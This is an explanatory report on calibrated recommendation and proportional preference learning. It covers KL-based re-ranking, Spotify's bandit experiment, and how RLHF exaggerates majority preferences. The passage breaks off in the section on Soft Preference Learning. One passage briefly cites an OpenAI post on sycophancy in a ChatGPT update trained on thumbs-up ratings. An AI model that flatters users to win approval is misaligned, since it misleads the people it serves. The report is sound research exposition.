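# What calibrated recommendation shows about representing minority tastes in AI assistants

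## What representing a minority taste means in recommenders and assistants

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue of films, songs or products. An AI assistant is a language model that answers users' requests. Developers train both on people's past choices, and people differ in what they choose. For example, one viewer likes mostly romance and some action, and most users of an assistant may like short answers while a smaller group likes long ones. Calibrated recommendation is a family of methods that match the mix of items recommended to a person to the mix in that person's past choices. Proportional preference learning, a newer line of work on language models, trains an assistant to give each kind of response about as often as people prefer it. Deployment complicates both approaches because users react to what the system shows them, and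 developers often train the next version on those reactions.

### How a recommender learns and ranks

A film service records what each user watched, rated or skipped. Its developers use these records to train a model that predicts a relevance score for any pairing of user and film, such as an expected rating or the probability of a click. Many services use collaborative filtering, which draws on the choices of people with similar histories. The service then sorts the films by score and shows the user the top of the list.

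Engagement data record what users did with a system's outputs, such as clicks, plays, ratings, a thumbs up or down, and continued use. Training on these data assumes that behaviour is a fair proxy for what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls this assumption useful for personalisation but imperfect, because clicks and views disproportionately capture quick reactions and miss considered choices.

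Sorting by score can also leave out a user's minority tastes, even when every score is correct. Suppose a user's history is mostly romance films with some action, and the model scores twenty romances slightly above the best action film. The top ten will then all be romances.

Researchers describe the mix with the person's interest distribution, which is the share of their past choices that falls in each category. In the standard calculation, set out in Corrêa da Silva and Jannach's 2025 survey of the field, *Calibrated Recommendations*, a film with four genres counts one quarter towards each, and films the user rated highly weigh more. A calibrated list has the same shares as the interest distribution. In an example from Steck's *Calibrated Recommendations*, the 2018 paper that gave the field its name, a history of 70 romance films and 30 action films leads to a list of about 70% romance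 and 30% action. Miscalibration is the distance between the shares a person sees and the shares in their interest distribution.

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives a single number for how far one probability distribution is from another. For each category, take the share in the person's history, p, and multiply it by the logarithm of p divided by the share on the list, q. Then add the results:

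KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Suppose the user with 70% romance and 30% action gets a list of nine romances and one action film. The romance term is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about −0.176, and the action term is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.330. The divergence is their sum, 0.154. A list with seven romances and three action films would score zero. A list with five of each is off by the same twenty percentage points in the other direction but scores only 0.082, so in this case underrepresenting the smaller interest raises the divergence more than overrepresenting it. Dropping action films altogether makes the divergence infinite.

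Popularity bias, a different fault, is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than people's tastes warrant. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) notes that some researchers also apply the term to lopsided training data. The survey uses it only for what the system shows, and calls the lopsidedness that already exists "natural bias". The distinction matters because some films please more people than others, and up to a point a recommender is working correctly when it shows them more often. The survey also describes a large field test at a North American retailer, where a recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones even more, so the niche products' share of sales fell, as did the overall diversity of sales. The reason to track shares is that a count of niche sales would have missed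 this decline.

### How an assistant learns from comparisons

Assistants get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests by having it imitate example answers. Second, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single score. Third, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

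The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters split evenly, the scores are equal. If 70% of them prefer A, the fitted gap between the scores is about 0.85. The gap therefore shows how divided the raters were over that pair, but not who preferred which. The optimisation that comes next determines whether the assistant's answers reflect that division.

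That optimisation has a brake. Developers reward high scores and subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the earlier model from which this stage of training began:

average score − β · KL(new model‖reference model)

A large β keeps the new model close to the reference model it started from, while a small β, according to Lambert, gives the optimiser more freedom to increase reward. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that high-scoring answers gain probability only relative to what they had under the reference model. An answer that the reference model almost never gave therefore needs a large score advantage, relative to β, to become common.

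The KL divergence in this formula runs in the opposite direction from the one in calibrated recommendation, so dropping a minority's answer entirely can incur only a modest penalty. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the new model gives only A. The penalty term is then ln(1/0.7), about 0.36 before multiplying by β, whereas the calibration measure would be infinite. The penalty discourages the model from dropping a less common answer but doesn't prevent it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that without any penalty, a group making up barely more than half of the raters gets its answer every time, an extreme case of what researchers call preference collapse.

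Paid raters supplied most of the early comparisons. Companies now also collect them from the public by showing two answers side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a response. Lambert notes that some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only for evaluation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company trained an April 2025 update to ChatGPT with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engagement data can thus shape an assistant much as they shape a recommender.

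### Two senses of minority taste

"Minority taste" can mean one person's lesser interest, such as action films for someone who mostly watches romances. It can also mean the preference of a small group, whose members may each have a single interest. A system can represent either kind well while representing the other poorly.

A hypothetical film service has 100 viewers who all watch the same amount. Ninety of them watch 70% action and 30% comedy, and ten watch only documentaries. If the service gives everyone a list of 70% action and 30% comedy, the lists are perfectly calibrated for the ninety, including their smaller interest in comedy, but the ten get no documentaries. If the service instead fills each person's list with their favourite genre, the ten get exactly what they watch, and documentaries make up 10% of all recommendations, the same as their share of viewing. But nobody is recommended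 a comedy, although comedies make up 27% of viewing.

Overall shares can also mislead by hiding errors within groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. In one group, 80% of people choose the first answer; in the other, 20% do. A model that gives each group the other's shares still produces a 50/50 split overall, even though both groups get the wrong mix. Wu and Bodhwani conclude more generally that a system can predict individuals well without covering the population, and can match the population yet give a particular user an unsuitable answer.

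### Three goals for an assistant that serves people who disagree

Work on language models has its own vocabulary for these aims. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave formal definitions of three kinds of pluralism:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that a public considers acceptable.
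- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a perspective or value when someone asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep the present rules. An Overton-pluralistic answer presents all three positions, regardless of how many people hold each one. A steerable model instructed to prioritize people with limited mobility reasons consistently from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked many times, gives the three positions in the same proportions as the population.

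Distributional pluralism is the most similar to calibrated recommendation because it is the only kind of pluralism that concerns proportions. It also requires specifying which population the model should match. The city's residents, the country's residents and the assistant's users could have three different distributions of opinion on car-free streets, and a model that matches one of them won't match the others.

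### How recommenders and assistants correspond

The comparison between the two fields rests on four pairs.

| Calibrated recommendation | Proportional preference learning |
|---|---|
| A list of items | Repeated answers to the same prompt |
| Genre | Kind of response |
| Ranking by relevance score | Optimisation against the reward model |
| One user's profile of past choices | The population of raters and their preferences |

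Ten places on a recommendation list correspond to ten answers to the same prompt. If three raters in ten prefer detailed answers, a proportional assistant gives a detailed answer about three times in ten, and KL divergence can measure its error as it does for a film list. The third row shows a risk common to both. Sorting by score fills the list with the leading genre, and optimising an assistant hard for score fills its answers with the leading response. This happens even when the scores correctly show that the lead is narrow.

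In the last row, "minority taste" has a different meaning. A calibrated film list protects one person's lesser interest, while a proportional assistant protects a small group's preference. The same arithmetic applies, but it benefits different people. They also experience it differently, because a viewer can scan a whole list while someone using an assistant usually reads one answer. Researchers have nonetheless treated the two fields together. Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on both a recommendation task and language models, and *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) groups recommendation systems and assistants as systems that suggest content in response to people's preferences or requests.

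### The loop, and the question it raises

*Human-AI Coevolution* finds that systems in that class share a feedback loop in which users' choices determine the training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides the loop into collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's results to users. A retraining round is one full pass through the loop, from deployment through data collection to the next trained version.

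A round can take months or hours. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, each with new training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, describes a cycle of about five hours that includes deploying a model, turning users' responses into reward signals, updating the model and testing it before release.

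Speed matters because small errors can compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a taste starts at its correct 30% share and each round cuts the share by one twentieth of its current size. The first round takes it to 28.5%, and no single round would look alarming. But after ten rounds, which take two days at Cursor's pace, it is down to about 18%. Errors might instead cancel out, or the loop might correct them if people who see too little of something seek it out and this shows up in the data.

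The central question is whether a proportion that is right at launch stays right after many retraining rounds, which a single measurement at launch cannot answer. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) recommends tracking outcomes every time developers retrain the system, partly because existing studies use different datasets and methods and often contradict one another. The result also depends on which record of a person's interests the recommendations are compared with. People's interests can change in response to what they see, and a system that keeps updating its record of those interests may match the latest record perfectly in every round. The system would then show zero miscalibration throughout, even as the minority taste it was meant to protect dwindled away.

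## The case for matching proportions: how calibrated recommendation works

Developers usually test a recommender offline by hiding some of each user's past choices, training the system on the rest, and counting how many of the hidden choices appear in the recommended list. Steck, a researcher at Netflix, argued that a system tuned for this test tends to drop a person's lesser interests, even if its data are free of bias. These are minority tastes in the first sense, within one person. When a household shares an account, though, the lesser interests on its record may be the main interests of whoever watches least.

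### Why accurate rankings drop lesser interests

Consider again the user with 70 romance films and 30 action films, and suppose the system's only information about each film is its genre. If it always predicts that the next film will be a romance, it is right 70% of the time. If it predicts romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time, it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Predicting in proportion therefore lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the most accurate list contains only romances.

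Real systems use more information than genre, so Steck's next thought experiment adds differences between films. The chance that the user plays a particular film is the chance that they choose its genre multiplied by the chance that they pick that film within the genre. In MovieLens 20 Million, a public collection of film ratings, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be picked as the tenth. The user in the example is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to choose romance as action. Because 2.33 is larger than 2.1, the tenth romance film is about 11% more likely to be played than the most popular action film, so romances fill all ten places.

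The example assumes that no film belongs to both genres and that the top film in each genre is equally appealing. On those assumptions, an action film enters the top ten only when romance makes up less than about 68% of someone's viewing, so an interest that accounts for 30% of it can be missing from the list entirely.

Instead of sorting, a system could draw a genre at random in proportion to the user's shares and then draw a film within that genre. Over many draws, the mix of genres would approach those shares. But random draws sometimes put an unlikely film near the top, so Steck expects this approach to find fewer of the hidden choices than sorting does.

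*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the conflict between accuracy and diversity to how developers measure accuracy. Standard measures count every good film on a list, as if the user could watch them all, but most people watch one film in an evening. In the paper's model, the user wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. A film of the wrong genre is worth nothing that evening, while films of the right genre vary in value, and the system can't predict which are best.

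If an average film of the wanted genre is worth 1 and the user watches all ten films on a list, ten romances are worth 7 on average, while seven romances and three action films are worth only 5.8. If the user watches only the best film on the list, and values follow an exponential distribution, ten romances are worth about 2.05, while the seven-three list is worth about 2.37, more than any other split. Replacing the third action film with an eighth romance would lose 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.1, and add only 0.7 × 1/8, or 0.0875, because the user already has seven romances to choose from.

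Peng and colleagues prove that proportional shares are best in this case as lists grow long. But the best shares depend on how film values are distributed. If values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the best long list is about 60% romance and 40% action. If a few films are worth vastly more than the rest, each extra romance has a chance of being one of them, and the best list can be 84% romance and 16% action, or even more lopsided. The model therefore supports including lesser interests more strongly than it supports giving them exactly 30%.

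### From two distributions to a list

Steck's method leaves the trained recommender as it is and reorders its output. It starts from two distributions over genres g for a user u. The target is the interest distribution:

p(g|u) = Σ w(u,i) · p(g|i) / Σ w(u,i)

The sums run over the films i that the user has played. p(g|i) is the share of film i that belongs to genre g, and the weight w(u,i) can be larger for recent plays. The distribution q(g|u) has the same form but covers the recommended films, and its weights can be larger for films near the top of the list.

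KL divergence measures the distance between the two, with one repair. Lists that omit one of the user's genres all score infinity, so the measure can't rank them against each other. Steck therefore mixes a little of the target into the list's distribution before comparing them:

q̃(g|u) = (1 − α) · q(g|u) + α · p(g|u), with α = 0.01

For the user with 70% romance and 30% action, a list of nothing but romances now scores 1.13 instead of infinity.

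KL divergence also penalizes a gap of the same size more heavily when the interest is small. Showing a genre 1% of the time to someone who plays it 2% of the time produces about twenty times as much divergence as showing a genre 49% of the time to someone who plays it 50% of the time. Other measures can also work. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a benchmark of 57 distance measures on film data in which four little-known ones did best on every dataset.

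The method then looks for the list I of N films that maximises

(1 − λ) · s(I) − λ · KL(p‖q̃)

where s(I) is the sum of the recommender's scores for the films on the list. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the formula returns the original ranking, and at 1 it ignores the scores and considers only the mix.

Optimizing for diversity, an older goal in the field, would produce a different list. With only two genres, the most diverse list is half romance and half action, whatever the user has watched. A calibrated list follows the user's history, so someone who has watched only romances gets only romances unless the developers add some weight for unseen genres, an extension Steck recommends.

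Checking every possible list is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten films from 100 candidates, the most common number in the studies that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed. Steck instead uses a greedy procedure, which starts with an empty list, tries each remaining film in the next place, keeps the one that scores highest on the formula, and repeats. Filling ten places this way takes 955 comparisons.

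### A four-film list built by hand

Suppose the recommender must pick four films for the same user. It has scored four romances at 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, and two action films at 0.80 and 0.78. Sorting by score would select the four romances. The table shows the greedy procedure with λ = 0.5. Within a genre, the highest-scoring film left is always the best choice, so each step compares only two films.

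| Place | Value with the best remaining romance | Value with the best remaining action film | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.117 (score 0.90) | −1.032 (score 0.80) | Romance |
| 2 | 0.323 (score 0.88) | 0.810 (score 0.80) | Action |
| 3 | 1.289 (score 0.88) | 1.103 (score 0.78) | Romance |
| 4 | 1.717 (score 0.86) | 1.640 (score 0.78) | Romance |

Adding another romance in second place would bring the total score to 1.78 and leave the divergence at 1.134, for a value of 0.323 (half the score minus half the divergence). Adding the action film brings the total score to only 1.70 but lowers the divergence to 0.081, for a value of 0.810, so it takes second place. After that the list has enough action, and the remaining places go to romances.

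The final list has three romances and one action film. Its total score is 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the four romances, and its divergence is 0.006 instead of 1.134. The total falls by only 0.04 because the action film's score of 0.80 is close to the 0.84 of the romance it replaces. If the best action film had scored 0.30, the same replacement would have lowered the total by 0.54.

The result also depends on λ. With these scores, λ = 0.04 moves the action film down to fourth place, and λ = 0.03 removes it. A system whose scores run from 1 to 5 would have different thresholds, so a value of λ that works in one system can't simply be copied to another.

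### What Steck's experiment found

Steck tested the method on MovieLens 20 Million, treating every rating of four stars or more as a play and discarding the rest. This left about 10 million plays of 21,000 films by 140,000 users. Steck hid 1% of the plays as a test set. The baseline was matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and film with a list of numbers (here 50). Steck tuned it for accuracy. The measure of accuracy was recall, the share of hidden plays that appear on the recommended list.

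| λ | Recall, top 10 | Miscalibration, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Miscalibration, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

Raising λ reduces recall little at first, but much more as λ approaches 1. On lists of ten, λ = 0.2 cuts miscalibration by almost a third with no visible loss of recall. At λ = 0.5, miscalibration is down by 60% and recall by 5%. Between 0.8 and 0.99, recall falls by almost half, while miscalibration, already low, drops from 0.128 to 0.054.

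Longer lists are much easier to calibrate. At λ = 0.95, the top 50 loses 80% of its miscalibration and only about 2% of its recall. One reason is that a list of ten is too short to reflect small shares. An interest that makes up 3% of someone's viewing would get about a third of a place on a list of ten, but one and a half places on a list of fifty. Steck suggests raising λ gradually while building the list, so that the top stays close to the original ranking and smaller interests appear further down.

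Averages don't show how widely users differ, so Steck looked separately at the tenth of users whose original lists were worst calibrated. Documentaries made up about 3% of their plays but were essentially absent from their top 50 recommendations. Musicals, westerns and IMAX films were also severely underrepresented, while action, adventure, crime and science fiction were mostly overrepresented. Re-ranking with λ = 0.99 brought the genre proportions much closer to those in each user's history. Drama was then slightly underrepresented, which freed places for smaller interests.

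These users are extreme cases by design, so the documentary result shows how bad the problem can get, not what most people see. The repair also used the strongest setting regularly used in the paper, which lowered recall in the top 50 by 10% across all users. It is uncertain whether viewers would notice that loss, because recall counts a film as a miss whenever the user has no hidden play of it, even if they would have enjoyed it.

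### Lists whose order matters

People pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom. Suppose the four places in the hand-built example receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the user's attention. If the action film is in second place, action gets 30% of the attention, exactly the user's share. Moving the film to fourth place reduces that to 10%, a change that counting the films in each genre would not detect.

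Steck's formula for q allows such weights, and the paper gives a guarantee that the greedy procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2022), in *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations*, point out that this guarantee doesn't carry over to lists whose places have unequal weights. It relies on submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns that applies to sets, which have no order. They also note that the formula can be negative, as in the first row of the hand-built example, and 63% of a negative number is not a meaningful target.

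Their solution replaces the divergence with an overlap measure, which is never negative and is highest when the two distributions match. One example comes from the Hellinger distance:

overlap = Σ √(p · q)

With the attention weights above, the overlap is 1, the maximum, when the action film is second and 0.967 when it is fourth. Kleinberg and colleagues define ordered submodularity, a version of diminishing returns for sequences. It requires that adding a film to the end of a list raises the list's value by at least as much as later swapping that film for another in the finished list would lower it. They prove that the greedy procedure always reaches at least half of the best possible value when this condition holds, and that many common overlap measures satisfy it.

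In *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2024) raise the guaranteed minimum to two thirds when each item has a single genre and the measure is based on the Hellinger distance. For items that mix genres, they reach 63% with a more complex algorithm. All of these are worst-case guarantees about how closely a list matches its target, and typical lists may do much better.

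The same paper argues that every session should be calibrated, instead of letting the shares even out over months. It cites a user study in which, after only about 15 minutes, people's ratings of a recommender varied with the quality of its results, and reasons that a user who gets a badly unbalanced session may leave. This is plausible, but the study varied the quality of recommendations in general, so applying its result to calibration is an inference.

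### Calibrating during training

Re-ranking can only use the candidates the recommender supplies, so if none of the 100 is a documentary, the final list won't include one. Re-ranking also takes time whenever a user opens the page. Some researchers have therefore moved calibration into training.

*DACSR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty to the training objective when the genre mix of the model's predictions departs from the user's history. Choosing the top ten is an all-or-nothing step that standard training methods can't adjust gradually, so the penalty uses the whole catalogue and gives high-scoring items the most weight. One network learns to predict the user's next choice, another learns to match the mix in the user's history, and a third combines them.

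On MovieLens-1M, a smaller set of film ratings, an ordinary model had a recall of 0.361 and a miscalibration of 0.855 in its top 20. Re-ranking with Steck's method left recall nearly unchanged at 0.362 and cut miscalibration to 0.732. The model from Chen and colleagues was more accurate, with a recall of 0.384, and slightly better calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.726. It also produced each list more than a hundred times faster, in about 0.0004 seconds instead of 0.06. In the top 10, however, re-ranking had lower miscalibration, 0.972 against 1.062. The recall of Chen and colleagues' model also dropped sharply when they gave calibration a very high weight.

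A simpler version of the model, with one network and the same penalty, had a miscalibration of 0.725 in the top 20 but a recall of only 0.366. The penalty therefore produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration, and the more complicated design mainly improved accuracy.

Jeon, Yoon and McAuley (2024), in *Calibration-Disentangled Learning and Relevance-Prioritized Reranking for Calibrated Sequential Recommendation*, object that the penalty in DACSR balances the whole catalogue, while users see only the top of the list. Their method, LeapRec, combines training with re-ranking. During training, the model learns to rank an item the user chose above one they didn't, both by ordinary score and after subtracting a penalty for how far each item's genres are from the user's history. This makes re-ranking for calibration less likely to push good items off the list.

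Like Steck's suggestion of a rising λ, LeapRec's re-ranking gives calibration more weight further down the list. The weight in place k is λ^(1/k), so with λ = 0.5 it rises from 0.5 in first place to 0.93 in tenth. In one example from a grocery dataset, the uncalibrated list for a customer who mostly bought drinks had a miscalibration of 1.59. With λ = 0.3, miscalibration fell to 0.10 as sweets and chocolate entered the list, and the English breakfast tea that the customer went on to buy stayed in first place.

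Jeon and colleagues tested LeapRec on films, books, groceries and video games, and it offered a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on all four. On the book data, accuracy rose along with calibration until λ reached 0.7. This result and the one from Chen and colleagues suggest that the steep accuracy losses in Steck's experiment were partly due to the technique. LeapRec also uses a different calibration target, which gives recent choices more weight than old ones. A list that follows recent choices is more likely to predict the next one.

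Greedy re-ranking remains popular partly because it is fast. Steck's greedy procedure took a little over an hour to re-rank the lists of about 242,000 users of the games platform Steam, while a method based on integer programming, which searches for an exact solution, took more than 25 hours. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) still uses Steck's re-ranking as its baseline for a news recommender, with target shares from outside the reader's history, such as the mix of articles that editors select.

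### How far the tests reach

Steck's experiment covers a single round. The system learned from plays in a fixed dataset, and its lists were compared with other plays from the same dataset. No user saw a calibrated list, and no later model learned from anyone's reaction to one. The paper warns that unbalanced recommendations could gradually narrow a person's interests, but it doesn't measure this, and it calls for work beyond the offline setting. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues, 2025) describes the concern that when one genre dominates a list, the user can choose little else, and the next lists become even more specialised. Like Steck's paper, it offers this as a reason for calibration, not as a finding.

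Later research has mostly used the same kind of test. Of the 53 papers in the survey by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 88% evaluated calibration offline, 8% ran user studies and one paper reported a live experiment. Almost every paper used film data. More than a quarter of the offline studies didn't explain how they split their data into training and test sets, and nobody had compared most of the methods under the same conditions. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach also observe that the papers report averages over all users, so a method meant to protect people's lesser interests can look good overall and still make some people's lists worse.

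The studies with people are small, and their results are mildly favourable. In one, 32 people rated recipe suggestions for a given basket of food. They clearly preferred both calibrated suggestions and diverse ones to those chosen purely for similarity, and rated the calibrated ones slightly higher than the diverse ones. In another, 500 people used a film recommender calibrated to give less popular, low-budget films more exposure. A well-tuned version changed what people chose without lowering their opinion of the recommendations, but they noticed the difference in fairness only when the system pointed it out.

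The only live experiment in the survey calibrated the popularity of items instead of their genre. The system promoted less popular items more often, and the click rate on recommendations didn't fall. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration may not always exist in practice. One test is limited evidence for that, but the result fits the suspicion that offline recall exaggerates how much accuracy is lost. They add that live tests often last only a few weeks, which makes long-term effects hard to predict.

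### Spotify's live test

A second live experiment was published after the survey's literature search. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Spotify's Home page, which shows users rows of music, podcasts and audiobooks, called shelves. Listening records are overwhelmingly music, so podcasts are a lesser interest for many users. Interest in podcasts also varies with the time of day and the day of the week, which an average over the past three months can't reflect.

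Spotify's system keeps Steck's formula and greedy procedure but changes the target. A contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that tries different options in different situations and sees the result only of the option it tried, selects the mix of music and podcasts. It works in three steps:

1. The system takes in the user's situation, including past listening, country, device, time of day and day of the week.
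2. It picks a target mix from a fixed set of possibilities and builds the page to match.
3. It records a reward of 1 if the user plays something from the page and 0 if not.

A neural network learns from these records which mix is most likely to lead to a play. In 1.5% of cases, the system picks a mix partly at random so that it keeps learning about alternatives. Feijer and colleagues first drew these mixes evenly from all possible ones, but many of the resulting pages were too far from users' tastes. Drawing from mixes close to each user's historical shares worked better.

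The offline comparison measured how often users played the type of content that the system had put first. The bandit beat calibration to the past 90 days of listening by 7.2% overall and 25.6% for podcasts. It beat calibration to the past seven days by 10.2% overall and 35% for podcasts, and a fixed blend that was the same for everyone by 2.8% overall and 16.6% for podcasts.

The team then ran a live A/B test in which some users got the bandit's pages and others got pages calibrated to their past 90 days.

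| Measure | Change with the bandit |
|---|---|
| Podcast plays per time shown | +36.6% |
| All plays per time shown | +3.93% |
| Total minutes streamed on Spotify | +1.28% |
| Share of users who started a stream from the Home page | +1.54% |

Spotify adopted the system in March 2025. The paper doesn't report the test's sample size, duration or margin of error, but the gain for podcasts is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

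The control group already had calibrated pages, so the experiment compares two ways of setting the target and can't show how calibration performs against no calibration at all. It does show that matching a person's average past shares didn't lead to the most listening. The gain in podcast plays per time shown could come from showing podcasts more often to the right people or at better moments. Feijer and colleagues don't report how the podcast share of the page changed.

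The new target also changes what protects a user's lesser interests. Steck's rule gives podcasts about 10% of the page if they make up 10% of someone's history, while Spotify's gives them whatever share makes a play most likely at that moment. That helped podcasts in this test, but if they stopped attracting plays, the same rule would reduce their share, and the user's history would be only one input to the prediction. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures short-term engagement and name long-term satisfaction as future work. They don't report whether podcasts kept their gains after the system had trained on listening that its own pages had influenced.

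## The case for proportional preference learning in language models

An assistant gives one answer at a time, so developers have no list to reorder. Any balance between tastes has to come from the probability of each answer, which is set in training. Here, a minority taste means the preference of a smaller group rather than one person's lesser interest.

The argument for proportional preference learning starts from the mathematical result that standard training represents majorities as far larger than they are. Researchers have proposed several remedies, which differ in the data they need and in what they match. None has yet been shown to closely match people's preferences in free-form text.

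### How standard training exaggerates a majority

Without the KL penalty, optimisation leads a model to give the majority's preferred answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term preference collapse for this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They traced the problem to the optimisation itself, whereas it had often been attributed to reward models that were too simple or had too little data.

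Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the ideal result of training with the penalty, whose weight is β, when raters choose between two answers, A and B:

1. If a share p of raters prefers A, the reward model fits a score gap for which e^gap equals p/(1 − p).
2. The model that best trades score against penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(score/β).
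3. Putting the fitted scores into that expression gives

P(A) ∝ P_ref(A) · p^(1/β)

The same expression holds for B, with 1 − p in place of p, and dividing both by their sum gives the probabilities. With an evenly split reference model, the majority's answer appears this often:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
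| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so standard training raises people's shares to a power between 10 and 100. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The formula describes training that reaches its optimum. Real runs often stop earlier, which reduces the exaggeration but leaves the target unchanged. But there is evidence of collapse in practice. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

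Setting β to 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model was evenly split. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and the reference model already gives A 80% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model gives A about 86% of the time. If the reference model instead gives A only 20% of the time, the trained model gives it about 27% of the time, even though most raters prefer it.

Lopsided reference models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues had Meta's open model Llama-2-7B write pairs of responses to the same prompts. The reference model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length is a likely cause. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

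### Replacing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would remove the exaggeration entirely. Their target, which they call preference matching, gives each response y a probability set only by its score r(y):

P(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′)

For two answers, this is the share of raters who prefer each one. They then added an unknown function R of the response's probability π to the score, and asked which R makes the target the best possible solution. R has to satisfy a differential equation:

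π · R″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

Its solutions are −log π plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Developers would therefore maximise the average score plus the entropy, each with a weight of 1, and drop the reference model. The guarantee assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum.

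The method produced garbled text when applied directly to language. With OPT-1.3B, another small model from Meta, perplexity rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and very high values usually mean unnatural writing. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows a vast number of possible responses, nearly all of them nonsense, and a reward that favours spreading probability across responses moves some of it onto the nonsense.

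Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They compared this conditional version with standard RLHF on a public dataset with 112,000 training examples of human preferences. They measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preference and the reward model's on pairs of generated responses.

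The divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57, with β = 1) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68, with β = 0.1). With the β values swapped, the best reductions were about 13% for Llama and 24% for OPT.

The remaining divergence is large. If raters split evenly between two answers and a model always gave the same one, its divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Llama's average after the improved training was more than twice that. The theory guarantees a match at the optimum, but the experiment ended far from a match. It also compared the model with a reward model's scores, so it can't show how well either model represented the raters.

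Another difficulty is that the formula applies to individual responses, while people mostly disagree about kinds of response. Suppose a question has ten natural short answers and 1,000 natural detailed ones, and 60% of raters prefer any short answer to any detailed one. Preference matching gives each short answer 1.5 times the probability of each detailed one. But there are 100 times as many detailed answers, so short answers appear only about 1.5% of the time. The Llama results are at least consistent with this problem. At β = 1, responses averaged 254 tokens with the conditional method and 108 with standard training.

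Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part is the entropy, with weight α. The other, with weight β, rewards responses that the reference model considers likely. They call the method Soft Preference Learning, and its ideal result is

P(A) ∝ P_ref(A)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

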